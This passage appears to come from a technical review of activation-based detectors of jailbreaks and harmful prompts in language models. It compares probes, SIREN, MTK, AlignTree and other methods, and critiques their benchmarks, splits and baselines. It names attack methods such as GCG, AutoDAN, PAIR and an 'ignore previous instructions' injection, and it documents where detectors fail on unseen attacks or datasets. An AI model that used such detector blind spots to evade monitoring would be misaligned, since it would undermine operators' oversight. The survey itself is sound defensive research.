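A logit-lens projection takes more compute than a linear probe. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so one projection takes about a billion operations per token, or roughly 6.5% of what the model uses.

Nikolenko and colleagues tested whether entropy trends separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The separation was good when the harmless prompts came from UltraChat and WildJailbreak, two large collections of training conversations. It collapsed with harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, which cover much the same sensitive topics as the harmful ones. Despite the paper's subtitle, the harmful prompts are mostly plain requests from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT rather than jailbreaks, and the team did not check whether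 any prompt obtained a harmful answer. The Llama and Gemma versions they list are also base models, which lack the chat and safety training that a jailbreak is meant to defeat.

| Average AUROC about 69% of the way through the model | Monotonicity, ordinary harmless prompts | Monotonicity, JailbreakBench harmless prompts | Kendall's $\tau$, ordinary | Kendall's $\tau$, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
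| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.941 | 0.348 | 0.798 | 0.351 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.941 | 0.347 | 0.752 | 0.417 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.759 | 0.436 | 0.796 | 0.320 |

Nikolenko and colleagues attribute the fall to overlap between the two classes. Some of the JailbreakBench prompts are borderline, such as one asking for an email that gets a user to give their login details, but another, about how to dispose of hazardous medical waste, is plainly harmless. Overlap alone would push the AUROC towards 0.5, and these values are below it. Against StrongREJECT requests, monotonicity on Llama had an AUROC of 0.09, so the harmless prompts nearly always scored as more harmful than the harmful ones. With a reversal this strong, monotonicity is probably measuring something other than harm.

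Prompt length is one possible explanation for the signal, since longer prompts contain more tokens and so tend to have a higher peak entropy. In the layer-by-layer results for Llama, the highest entropy in the prompt separates the ordinary datasets with an AUROC of 0.930 at the first layer, almost as well as the best trend feature does in the middle layers. The model has barely begun to combine the tokens at that point, so the score is unlikely to reflect an understanding of harm. Nikolenko and colleagues acknowledge that length affects entropy, and they leave comparisons with detectors based on length, topic or wording to future work. They present the signal as a diagnostic and not as a finished detector, which seems right.

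### Changes from layer to layer

Zhang and colleagues' method, manifold trajectory kinetics (MTK), instead records which known prompts are nearest to a new one at every layer. They hypothesize that a jailbreak starts out close to harmful requests, because it contains one, and moves towards harmless prompts in later layers, because the model ends up answering it. A detector that reads a single layer could therefore miss a jailbreak if it resembles harmless prompts at that layer.

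MTK starts with a reference bank of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts and stores the activation of each prompt's last token at every layer. When a new prompt arrives, MTK sorts the 1,600 reference prompts at each layer by how close their activations are to the new prompt's, nearest first. It then averages the positions of the ten nearest harmless prompts. If the ten nearest neighbours are all harmless, their positions are 1 to 10 and the average is 5.5. If twenty harmful prompts are closer than any harmless one, the average is at least 25.5. A model with 32 layers therefore gives a list of 32 numbers for each new prompt, and MTK discards that prompt's activations.

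An isolation forest, a set of decision trees that split the data at random points, then decides whether the list is unusual. An unusual example ends up alone after few splits, so a short path through the trees means a high anomaly score. Zhang and colleagues fit the forest only on harmless prompts and set the threshold so that a chosen share of harmless prompts score above it.

The search for neighbours requires little compute. For Llama 2 7B, comparing one vector per layer with 1,600 stored vectors takes about 0.6 billion operations per prompt, less than a twentieth of what the model uses to process a single token.

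MTK had the highest AUROC in 31 of the 40 combinations of four models and ten attacks, and averaged between 0.923 and 0.953 per model. SelfDefend, which asks a GPT model to judge the prompt, was the strongest baseline overall and averaged 0.837 to 0.855. Zhang and colleagues also report that MTK is more robust to adaptive attack than four older detectors.

Zhang and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag about 5% of ordinary instructions, then tested it on a harder set, OR-Bench, which collects harmless but alarmingly worded prompts that models tend to refuse. SelfDefend flagged 55% of these prompts, HSF 32%, HiddenDetect 6% and MTK 2%. At the same threshold, MTK caught 95% of attacks made with GCG, a method that appends an optimised string to the request.

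MTK got some help from its bank of reference prompts. A quarter of the harmless prompts come from OR-Bench, and some of the harmful ones come from AdvBench, which is also the source of the requests in the test attacks. Zhang and colleagues say the bank and the test set come from different datasets, but their list of sources contradicts this. When they trained the other detectors on the same number of OR-Bench prompts, false alarms mostly fell, but so did detection. SaP, which learns a boundary around safe activations, went from catching 73% of attacks to 41%. Access to OR-Bench therefore doesn't explain all of MTK's advantage. The composition of the bank does matter, though. When it had one source of harmless prompts and one of harmful prompts, MTK's average AUROC on Llama 2 was 0.880.

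The baselines' scores are harder to trust. In the OR-Bench comparison, SmoothLLM, a defence that makes random changes to the prompt and compares the answers, caught 95% of GCG attacks while flagging 6% of ordinary prompts. Those rates imply an AUROC of at least 0.89 on those prompts, but in the main comparison its AUROC for GCG on Llama 2 is 0.551. The main comparison used different harmless prompts, drawn from ToxicChat and OR-Bench, but SmoothLLM flagged only 4% of OR-Bench. Either it does very badly on ToxicChat, or something else in the set-up changed between the two tests.

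### One jailbreak region or several

All these methods assume that jailbreaks have something in common inside the model. Mia, Molto and colleagues (2026) make the strongest version of this claim in *GUARD-SLM*, where they say that jailbreaks are visible at every layer. They plotted the last token's activations for harmless prompts, plain harmful requests and nine kinds of jailbreak in two dimensions using t-SNE, which keeps similar points close together. Harmless prompts formed compact groups, and plain harmful requests partly overlapped with them at some layers. The jailbreaks formed clearly separate clusters, further from the harmless prompts than the plain requests were.

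Their detector, GUARD-SLM, standardises the last token's activation at one layer and classifies it with a support vector machine that uses the kernel

$$K(a, b) = e^{-\gamma \|a - b\|^2}$$

The kernel is close to 1 for similar vectors and close to 0 for distant ones, so the classification depends mostly on nearby training examples. Such a classifier can draw a separate boundary around each cluster, even if the attacks don't share a direction. On Llama 2 7B with HarmBench requests, GUARD-SLM reduced the success rate to 0% for eight of the nine attacks and to 0.74% for the ninth. But the training data contains all nine kinds of attack, and the comparison with other defences gives only attack success rates, which would also be 0% for a detector that blocked every prompt.

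Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, projected the activations of seven families of jailbreak on Llama 3.1 8B into three dimensions using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data varies most. The families lay in different places, some more spread out than others, and several partly overlapped with harmless prompts, including those from XSTest that merely sound dangerous. Dang and colleagues conclude that a defence should adapt to each prompt. Their method measures how widely the model's attention spreads during the answer and rescales one layer's output accordingly, so it is a defence rather than a detector.

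The two sets of plots conflict less than they seem to. A t-SNE plot tends to exaggerate the gaps between groups, and the distances between its clusters mean little. A projection to three dimensions can make groups overlap even when they are well apart in the other 4,093 dimensions. Dang and colleagues say that their plots do not settle whether a shared safety direction exists. Attack families could occupy seven regions and still all lie on the same side of a flat boundary, in which case a linear probe would catch them all. Separating the training examples doesn't prove much either, because a flat boundary can almost always do so when there are fewer examples than dimensions, however the examples are labeled.

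Detection scores are better evidence than plots. On Llama 3 8B, HSF had an AUROC of 0.840 for DrAttack, which splits a request into parts, but 0.216 for requests translated into Zulu and 0.002 for an automated attack called SAA. An AUROC of 0.002 means that HSF separates SAA prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly, but rates the harmless ones as more likely to be attacks. On SAA, HiddenDetect scored 0.088, the gradient-based GradSafe 0.065, and MTK 0.938. SAA prompts therefore do produce unusual activations, but they differ from those DrAttack produces, and a score that rises for one attack can fall for another.

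Lin and colleagues found similar evidence when they trained Alert's type of classifier on ordinary hidden states from the fourth layer of Llama 3, again with plain harmful requests and no jailbreaks. It caught none of the AutoDAN prompts (an F1 of 0%). Mia and colleagues included AutoDAN prompts in their training data and separated them from harmless prompts using hidden states from equally early layers, although on a different model. At those layers, jailbreaks therefore seem to differ from harmless prompts in different ways than plain harmful requests do.

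However, Alert's success with context and gating features suggests that these features carry a signal common to plain and disguised requests. In the 200 entries that Lin and colleagues selected as the most useful for finding this signal, jailbreaks stayed within one standard deviation of plain harmful requests, while many harmless prompts did not. They also found that the template part of a jailbreak lies much further from normal text than the request inside it. This would explain why whole prompts scatter, since the templates differ even when the requests are alike. The evidence is therefore against a single region for jailbreaks as such, at least in the hidden states that most detectors use, and moderately supports a shared trace of the harmful request. This evidence remains tentative because it covers only three attacks and includes no harmless requests in the same templates.

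Researchers also disagree about which layers show the difference. Lin and colleagues favour the third and fourth layers, while Nikolenko and colleagues favour those from about 50% to 85% of the model's depth. MTK does better with the deeper half of the layers than with the shallower half, and best with all of them. Dang and colleagues find the clearest separation in early to middle layers, though the exact depth varies by model. But they compared harmful requests with school maths problems, which differ in topic as well as in harm. Each team measured a different quantity and used different harmless prompts, so these results can't establish which layer is best for detection in general.

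### The missing linear probe

None of these four detector papers compares its method with a plain linear probe trained on the same data.

| Detector | What it adds to a linear probe | Closest comparison in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Features from inside the layer, token weights, neural networks | The same type of neural network on averaged hidden states from layer 4 |
| Entropy trends | Logit lens and trend measures | None; a comparison with probes is future work |
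| MTK | Neighbour ranks across all layers | HSF, a small neural network on the last layer |
| GUARD-SLM | A nonlinear boundary | Other defences only, none of them a probe |

Alert's comparison comes closest, but its evidence against hidden states is weaker than it looks. Accuracy on AutoDAN rose from 49% with the hidden states of layer 4 to 94% with the context and gating features, and to 98% when the token weights were added. However, the fourth of 32 layers is an unusual layer to probe. Kramár and colleagues read a middle layer, where the model has processed far more of the prompt's meaning. Lin and colleagues' case against hidden states also rests partly on examining one entry at a time, whereas a linear probe can combine thousands of weak signals.

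The missing test would be especially easy to run for MTK. Its reference bank already contains activations from every layer for 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts, which is enough to train a linear probe on each layer. If the best of those probes also had an average AUROC near 0.94 on the ten attacks, following the prompt's neighbours through the layers would add nothing to detection.

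## Trained probes on public benchmarks

Other researchers train a classifier on labelled activations without a hypothesis about how jailbreaks work. Several compare their classifier directly with open guard models, and most of these report that it performs better, often despite being hundreds of times smaller.

### Neurons from every layer

*LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison. Its detector, SIREN, averages each layer's activations over all tokens in the text, then trains one linear probe per layer. A penalty on the absolute size of the probe's weights pushes most of them to zero. In each layer, SIREN keeps the fewest entries of the activation vector whose weights add up to a chosen share of the total, usually between 60% and 90%. These entries are the layer's "safety neurons".

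Next, SIREN multiplies the selected entries by a weight for their layer:

$$\alpha_\ell = \frac{f_\ell - f_{\min}}{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}$$

Here $f_\ell$ is the F1 score of layer $\ell$'s probe on validation data. If the probes' scores ranged from 70% to 79%, a layer at 76% would get a weight of 0.67 and the worst layer a weight of 0. SIREN joins the weighted entries from all layers into one vector and passes it to a neural network with two or three hidden layers.

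Jiao and colleagues trained SIREN on 236,528 examples from seven public datasets of prompts and responses, and tested it on other examples from the same datasets. They built it on the general models that the guard models started from, using Llama 3 models for the comparison with Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3 models for the comparison with Qwen3Guard, a newer family of guard models. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless texts.

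| Underlying model | Average of seven: SIREN / guard | OpenAI Moderation: SIREN / guard | WildGuard: SIREN / guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 85.6 / 81.7 | 91.3 / 75.9 | 86.5 / 89.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 85.7 / 70.7 | 92.9 / 67.5 | 86.5 / 78.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 86.7 / 83.4 | 91.2 / 78.3 | 88.3 / 90.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.3 / 77.0 | 92.0 / 85.3 | 86.7 / 81.3 |

SIREN has the higher average in every comparison, but more than half of its lead over Qwen3Guard comes from one dataset, OpenAI Moderation. OpenAI published that dataset as a single test set of 1,680 prompts, and Jiao and colleagues list 1,344 of them, exactly 80%, as training examples. They apparently made their own split, so SIREN was trained on OpenAI's labels for most of what is normally a test set. Both sizes of Qwen3Guard beat SIREN by more than two points on WildGuard, the dataset with the most deliberate coverage of jailbreaks,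 and are slightly ahead on ToxicChat.

On Qwen3 4B, the best single-layer linear probe reaches an average F1 of around 79%, about four points below Qwen3Guard. SIREN's second stage adds roughly eight points, but it is hard to tell which part of that stage is responsible. Neuron selection doesn't seem to help, since SIREN scores 85.7% on Llama 3.2 1B with every neuron and 85.8% with 13% of them. The layer weights add 1.3 points over equal weights on the two smallest models, but the neural network could in principle learn that scaling itself, and all the experiments use one random seed. Most of the gain must therefore come from joining the layers or from the nonlinear classifier. Jiao and colleagues did not train a linear classifier on the joined layers, which would have separated these two explanations.

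SIREN has 14 million trainable parameters on Qwen3 4B, compared with the guard model's 4 billion, which is the basis for the claim of 250 times fewer. The ratio reflects SIREN's light training, which took 6 GPU-hours, but it is a poor guide to the compute needed to run the detector, because SIREN needs activations from the whole 4-billion-parameter model. Unless that model is the one being protected, running SIREN takes about as much compute as running a guard model.

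Jiao and colleagues estimate that the guard model uses about four times as much compute as SIREN. That ratio appears to count four passes for the four tokens the guard model generates and one pass for SIREN, but to leave out processing the 128-token input, which both detectors must do. With that processing included, the guard model needs only 2% to 3% more compute than SIREN, plus whatever it needs to process its own instructions.

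SIREN can also score a response while the model is writing it, by averaging the activations of the tokens so far. Jiao and colleagues tested this on Think, a set of reasoning traces they had not used for training. SIREN caught more harmful traces than a streaming version of Qwen3Guard at every point they checked. But this test contains only harmful traces, so a detector that flags too readily would also do well on it.

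### A network on the last layer

Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, use a much simpler input: the last token's activation at the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B. A six-layer neural network classifies it as harmful or harmless. They give the network's size as 12.6 million parameters, although the layer widths they list add up to 13.9 million. (The first two layers alone have 12.6 million.)

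Khatri and colleagues trained and tested the network on three datasets and report F1 scores of 99.1% on WildJailbreak, 82.7% on BeaverTails and 83.5% on Aegis 2.0. The WildJailbreak score does not measure jailbreak detection, because they kept only the dataset's plain requests and excluded its adversarial ones. They wanted to classify the intent of a prompt, not detect attacks. They also split these roughly 100,000 prompts at random, so the test prompts come from the same pool as the training prompts.

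Khatri and colleagues did not run any guard models and took their scores from earlier papers. By those figures, WildGuard scores higher than the probe on BeaverTails (84.4% to 82.7%) and lower on Aegis 2.0 (81.9% to 83.5%). Llama Guard 2 scores lower than the probe on both. Khatri and colleagues describe the guard models as more than 1,000 times larger than the probe, but a 7-billion-parameter model is a little over 500 times larger.

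No false-positive rates are reported. On Aegis 2.0, 85.8% of the prompts the probe flagged were harmful, and it caught 81.4% of all harmful prompts. If the benchmark had equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the probe must have flagged about 13% of the harmless ones.

Khatri and colleagues also conclude that models hold safety information in a "linearly separable form". They did not train a linear probe, and results from a six-layer network cannot establish linear separability.

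### Combining scores from several layers

Like SIREN, Sentinel uses more than one layer, but it does so differently. Liu, He and colleagues train a separate two-layer network on the last token's activation at each layer of the model (*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, USENIX Security 2026). Neighbouring layers carry much the same information, so Sentinel keeps only a few intermediate layers whose networks respond differently to various attacks. A logistic regression, which has the same form as a linear probe, then combines the networks' scores.

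Liu and colleagues report that their detector, which has fewer than 5 million parameters, outperforms Llama Guard 3 8B on seven open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They also report that its accuracy stays above 94% under attack, including attacks adapted using access to the model's internals, while baseline moderation falls below 70%.

The choice of benchmarks probably helps Sentinel. Three of the seven, I2P, SneakyPrompt and MMA, are collections of prompts for image generators. One of the paper's examples pairs a mildly suggestive caption about three people in a living room, which it treats as harmful, with an innocent version of the same scene. Meta wrote Llama Guard's categories for conversations with a chat assistant, and a guard model that follows them could reasonably classify such a caption as safe.

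Liu and colleagues also compare Sentinel with the protected model's own refusals and find that Sentinel has half as many misses. Interpreting this result requires knowing how many harmless prompts each rejects. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that the advantage of such monitors disappears when the false-alarm rates are equal.

*AlignTree* (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2026) feeds two kinds of features to a random forest of 50 shallow decision trees, which produces a score. The first is the projection of the last token's activation onto the refusal direction, which gives one number per layer. For the second, Goren and colleagues train support vector machines with the same kind of kernel as GUARD-SLM's, at every layer and at eight token positions (the first three and the last five). They keep the most accurate ones, half as many as there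 are layers. For a model with 32 layers, they train 256 classifiers and keep 16, so the forest receives 48 numbers per prompt.

They set the threshold to maximise a version of the F1 score that favours precision (the share of flags that are correct) over recall (the share of harmful prompts caught):

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\beta^2\,\text{precision}+\text{recall}}, \qquad \beta = 0.2$$

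With $\beta$ this small, a detector with 99% precision and 60% recall scores 0.966, higher than a detector with 95% precision and 95% recall would. On Qwen2.5 7B, the chosen threshold was 0.88.

| Attack success rate, without / with AlignTree | MalwareGen | PromptInject | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 91% / 4% | 50% / 41% | 51% / 6% | 48% / 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9% / 5% | 43% / 18% | 14% / 9% | 0% / 0% |
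| Gemma 3 12B | 24% / 10% | 50% / 40% | 36% / 10% | 6% / 1% |

AlignTree mostly does better against attacks that resemble its training data. The forest's training set includes prompts made with two automated attacks, PAIR and AutoDAN, and AlignTree stops most of the different PAIR and AutoDAN prompts used in testing on the two models where they often succeeded. It helps much less against PromptInject, which tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and is absent from the training set. MalwareGen is also absent, but its requests for malicious code resemble the plain harmful requests that Goren and colleagues included.

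AlignTree caused no additional refusals on these three models, but the harmless test questions came from benchmarks of everyday reasoning and school science, so they were unlikely to look like attacks. Goren and colleagues left guard models out of the experiment to focus on defences that need no extra model. The strongest text-based baseline they included, AutoDefense, has several language-model agents discuss whether a text is harmful. It cut PromptInject's success rate to between 0% and 5%, far below the rate with AlignTree, but it used much more computation and refused more harmless questions.

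### Polynomial probes

None of these papers shows cleanly whether a complicated classifier beats a linear probe on the same activations. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, do. Because it is a weighted sum, a linear probe cannot express a rule such as "harmful only when both of these entries are high". Their truncated polynomial classifier adds products of entries:

$$P_n(z) = w_0 + w \cdot z + \sum_{k=2}^{n}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \lambda_r^{[k]}\left(u_r^{[k]} \cdot z\right)^k$$

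Here $z$ is the average activation of all tokens at one layer, and $w_0 + w \cdot z$ is an ordinary linear probe. For each higher order $k$, the classifier takes the dot product of $z$ with each of $R$ learned directions $u_r^{[k]}$, raises it to the power $k$, and adds up the results with weights $\lambda_r^{[k]}$. Squaring the dot product produces the products of all pairs of entries in $z$, and cubing it produces the products of all triples. A separate weight for every pair would take about 29 million parameters on Gemma 3 27B, while the squared term takes about 344,000 with the 64 directions that Oldfield and colleagues use.

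They train the linear probe first, freeze it, train the squared term on top, freeze that, and continue up to the fifth order. The polynomial therefore works as a classifier when cut off after any term, so the detector can stop early. After each term, the detector applies the sigmoid to the running total and stops if the result is below a chosen value $\tau$ or above $1-\tau$. With $\tau = 0.1$, it stops after the linear stage for a prompt with a logit of 4 (a probability of 0.98), but goes on to the squared term for a prompt with a logit of 0.5 (a probability of 0.62).

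On Gemma 3 27B, stopping early often gave about the same F1 score as the full polynomial while using little more compute than the linear probe. The absolute saving is tiny because even the full polynomial has only about 1.4 million parameters, 0.005% as many as the protected model.

Oldfield and colleagues trained all their probes on WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train WildGuard. The table gives F1 scores as percentages, averaged over five training runs.

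| Protected model | Linear probe, validation | Linear probe, test | Neural network, test | Polynomial, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.83 | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95.77 | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 97.37 | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.10 | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial probe beats the linear probe on all four models, by between 0.04 and 1.35 points. With about 1,700 test prompts, the 0.83-point gain on Gemma is perhaps fifteen prompts. Averaging over training runs does not remove the chance variation from which prompts are in the test set. On Llama 3.2, a simpler probe that uses only products of pairs of activations scored 84.78%, better than the fifth-order polynomial. Oldfield and colleagues found accuracy gains of up to 10% for some categories of harm on some models, so the averages may hide a few cases where the extra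 terms help.

The gap between the first two columns of scores is far bigger. The validation prompts are a random fifth of WildGuardMix's training set, while the test prompts are a separate set with human labels. The same linear probe scores 10 to 12 points lower on the test prompts, even though both sets come from WildGuardMix. The choice of split therefore affects the score about ten times as much as the choice of classifier, and the 99.1% that Khatri and colleagues report comes from a random split.

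The polynomial also shows how much each combination of entries contributed to a decision. For a prompt asking how to build a nuclear bomb, the linear and squared terms gave a logit of 18.11, and the strongest pairs of entries contributed 0.005 each. An operator would learn very little from a list of thousands of contributions that small. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that the combinations have no obvious meaning to a person.

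The 2025 paper *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* identifies 55 linear directions for different kinds of harm and finds that one dominant direction captures much of their common structure. This suggests why linear probes are so hard to outperform. If most harmful requests move the activations in the same direction, a probe gains little from also using products of activation entries.

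### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder changes the probe's input instead of its form. It is a small network that rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a long list of features $f$, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the vector from that list. In the simplest version,

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

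where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first part of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ makes the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ accurate, and the second keeps most features switched off. The few that are active often correspond to something a person can name, such as weapons or deception.

A detector built on these features could show the operator why it flagged a prompt. *ConceptGuard* (2025), for example, links the features to jailbreak themes and builds rules on top of them. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which introduced Google DeepMind's autoencoders for Gemma 2, leaves open whether such features also help detect jailbreaks when compared with fair baselines.

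*Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* (Rahman, 2026) introduces SAEGuardBench, a benchmark that compares eight detection methods across six datasets and four models.

| Protected model | AUROC, raw activations | AUROC, autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.949 | 0.712 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.867 | 0.477 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.922 | 0.709 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.949 |

Raw activations outperformed autoencoders on every model. Rahman reports that this also held with larger autoencoders, at other layers and with nonlinear classifiers. He attributes the result to autoencoders being trained to minimize reconstruction error, which favors preserving the directions along which activations vary most. If activations vary little along a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts, dropping it adds almost nothing to the error. Consistent with this, one component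 of the activations' safety-related variation accounted for 13% of the variance in the reconstruction but 58% of the variance in what the autoencoder left out.

The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. An AUROC of 0.477 on Llama 3.1 8B is slightly worse than guessing, but it seems unlikely that the autoencoder removed all information about harm. When Rahman gave a classifier both the raw activations and the autoencoder features, it reached between 88% and 106% of the raw probe's performance. At the low end, the classifier did worse than the raw probe even though it could have ignored the extra features. This looks like overfitting, which may also explain part of the gap in the table.

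Rahman proposes InterpGuard, which uses a linear probe on raw activations to flag harmful prompts. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.957 on held-out jailbreak datasets. For flagged prompts only, InterpGuard then lists the ten strongest autoencoder features as an explanation. These included a safety-related concept in 98% of harmful samples, but that figure means little without the corresponding share for harmless prompts.

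Autoencoders may be more useful for changing what a model does than for detecting jailbreaks. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) reports that steering a model with publicly available autoencoders worked better than alternative defences.

### Prototypes in a text encoder

*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) also tests whether extra structure helps, but its vectors come from MPNet, a small encoder that turns a text into a single vector, rather than from the protected model. The detector therefore belongs with the text-based detectors, although it resembles a probe.

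They first fine-tune the encoder on pairs of texts, so that two harmful or two harmless texts get similar vectors and a mixed pair gets dissimilar ones. They then group the harmful examples into clusters, do the same with the harmless ones, and store the centre of each cluster as a prototype. A new text gets the score

$$p = \frac{e^{-d_h/T}}{e^{-d_h/T} + e^{-d_b/T}}$$

where $d_h$ and $d_b$ are the distances to the nearest harmful and the nearest harmless prototype, and $T$ sets how sharply the score reacts to the difference. Distances of 0.2 and 0.5 with $T = 0.1$ give a score of 0.95.

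The baseline is a plain linear classifier on the same vectors. On WildGuardMix, its accuracy was 94.43%, compared with 94.13% for the prototypes. Qiu and Li also built three larger classifiers, which receive the vector plus an increasing number of measurements based on the clusters. The largest also receives the predictions of the simpler ones. The three larger classifiers scored 94.55%, 94.49% and 94.69%, at most 0.26 points above the plain classifier. On WildJailbreak and BeaverTails, all three did slightly worse than the plain classifier.

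More fine-tuning to separate the harmful clusters from one another did not help on WildGuardMix either. The clusters became much more distinct, but the prototype detector's AUROC fell from 0.986 to 0.961. However, the prototypes needed 66% to 75% fewer labelled examples than the classifier.

Qiu and Li's paper also shows how a threshold can fail in use. For TomGibbs, a dataset of multi-turn attacks, they chose thresholds on complete prompts, then scored each conversation turn by turn and blocked it if any turn exceeded the threshold. The plain classifier blocked every harmless conversation, while the prototype detector blocked 22% of them when it could read the earlier turns. However, one fine-tuning round earlier, the plain classifier was more accurate (87.6% to 83.5%), so the prototype detector isn't clearly better.

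### How much of the lead over guard models survives

Qiu and Li also compared their prototype detector with Llama Guard 3 8B. The result serves as a control for the activation papers because the detector is a small encoder that reads only text. It was more accurate than Llama Guard by 9 to 24 percentage points on four datasets, a gap at least as large as SIREN's average lead of 9 points of F1 over the same guard model. Unlike Llama Guard, the prototype detector had thousands of labelled examples from each dataset. For WildGuardMix and BeaverTails, Qiu and Li even pooled the official training and test sets before dividing them again.

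On BeaverTails, the plain classifier on the encoder's vectors had an F1 score of 83.6%. Using activations from Llama 3.1 8B, Khatri and colleagues' network scored 82.7% and SIREN scored 83.8%. The three teams used different splits and two versions of F1, so these scores can't rank the methods. But if the activations of an 8-billion-parameter model gave a large advantage on this task, it should still have been visible in the scores.

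Jiao and colleagues provide a closer test by training SIREN on the guard models' own activations. Compared with the guard models' standard outputs, this raised average F1 from 77.0% to 87.1% for Llama Guard 3 8B and from 83.4% to 87.6% for Qwen3Guard 4B. Evidently, the activations already contained most of the information needed to match the benchmark labels, and the standard outputs followed different criteria. With the same classifier and training data, the guard models' activations gave slightly better results than the general models' (87.1% to 86.3% for Llama, 87.6% to 86.7% for Qwen).

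The fairest baseline for a probe is a text classifier fine-tuned on the same data, and the papers offer two approximations. BeaverDam, which the creators of BeaverTails trained on that dataset, scored an F1 of 89.9% in Khatri and colleagues' comparison, 7 points above their probe. WildGuard was trained on the same data as Oldfield and colleagues' probes. It scored 85.5% on the adversarial test prompts alone, while the linear probes scored between 83% and 88% on the full test set, which also contains plain requests. Plain requests are usually easier, so WildGuard probably does at least as well as the probes overall. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) similarly describes Latent Guard, an earlier activation-based detector, as comparable to Llama Guard, not better.

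These comparisons were also made far from the false-positive rates an operator would use. At the thresholds Qiu and Li chose, their plain classifier flagged 5% of harmless inputs on WildGuardMix and 17% on BeaverTails. SIREN's F1 scores and those of Khatri and colleagues don't show which detector would catch more attacks at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

Text classifiers trained on the same kind of data matched or beat the activation-based detectors, so very little of the reported lead in accuracy remains. The saving in compute is much better supported, provided that the activations come from the protected model. A linear probe on those activations gets within about four points of Qwen3Guard's F1 for almost no additional compute, and combining several layers may close the rest of the gap.

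## Tests on unseen datasets and controlled checks of what probes learn

Researchers usually test a probe by pooling several datasets, shuffling them and holding out part of the mixture. The probe has therefore been trained on other prompts from every source in the test set. This makes the test easier than real traffic, where both the attacks and the ordinary requests differ from the training data.

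A shuffled split, which puts prompts from the same datasets in both the training and test sets, overstates a probe's accuracy because public datasets are easy to recognise and the dataset a prompt comes from often reveals its label. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), from the security company Zenity, uses 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts. It merges one very small dataset into a similar one, leaving 17. Six of these contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, such as emails from the energy company Enron. A probe could therefore learn to classify anything formatted like an Enron email as harmless without learning to recognise attacks.

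Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, using the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. It was correct 89% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing. Based on the dataset sizes he lists, always predicting the more common label in each prompt's dataset would correctly label 90% of the prompts.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes this help. With datasets $D_1$ to $D_K$, researchers train $K$ probes and test each on the one dataset it has not seen:

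$$\text{score}_i = M\left(f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i},\; D_i\right)$$

Here $f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i}$ is a probe trained on every dataset except $D_i$, and $M$ is a measure such as accuracy. The method comes from research on how well classifiers transfer between domains, and Fomin applied it to detectors of malicious prompts. His "malicious" class covers jailbreaks, plain harmful requests, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in an email or other text that the model processes.

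A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B's last layer had an AUROC of 0.996 on shuffled data and 0.912 on held-out datasets. The drop was similar for Gemma 3 27B (0.999 to 0.920) and larger for two small Qwen3.5 models, which fell to 0.845 and 0.829. The held-out figures pool scores from 17 separately trained probes. The same score may mean different things for different probes, so the figures may understate how well each probe ranks prompts. But an operator faces a similar problem when choosing a threshold, because the best one ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another and can't be known in advance for new traffic.

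| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy, source seen in training | Accuracy, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Password extraction | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and hijacked instructions, half harmless | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and role-play, 60% harmless | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Harmless emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | Prompt injections, 63% harmless | 80.2% | 77.7% |
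| SafeGuard | Manipulated context, 70% harmless | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two accuracy columns use different samples of each dataset, but that can explain only a little of the larger gaps. On Enron, the false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%.

Differences between sources that a probe can detect can't explain the whole fall in accuracy. Accuracy fell by 25 points on Jayavibhav, where half the prompts are malicious and the source therefore doesn't help predict the label. Datasets also differ in what their creators count as malicious, and a probe can't learn the definition used in a dataset that was left out of its training.

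Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none changed average accuracy by as much as two points. The most informative was removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the source. This lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference, so the probe evidently needs some of the source-identifying directions to recognise attacks. Fomin does not claim that source-specific features cause the gap.

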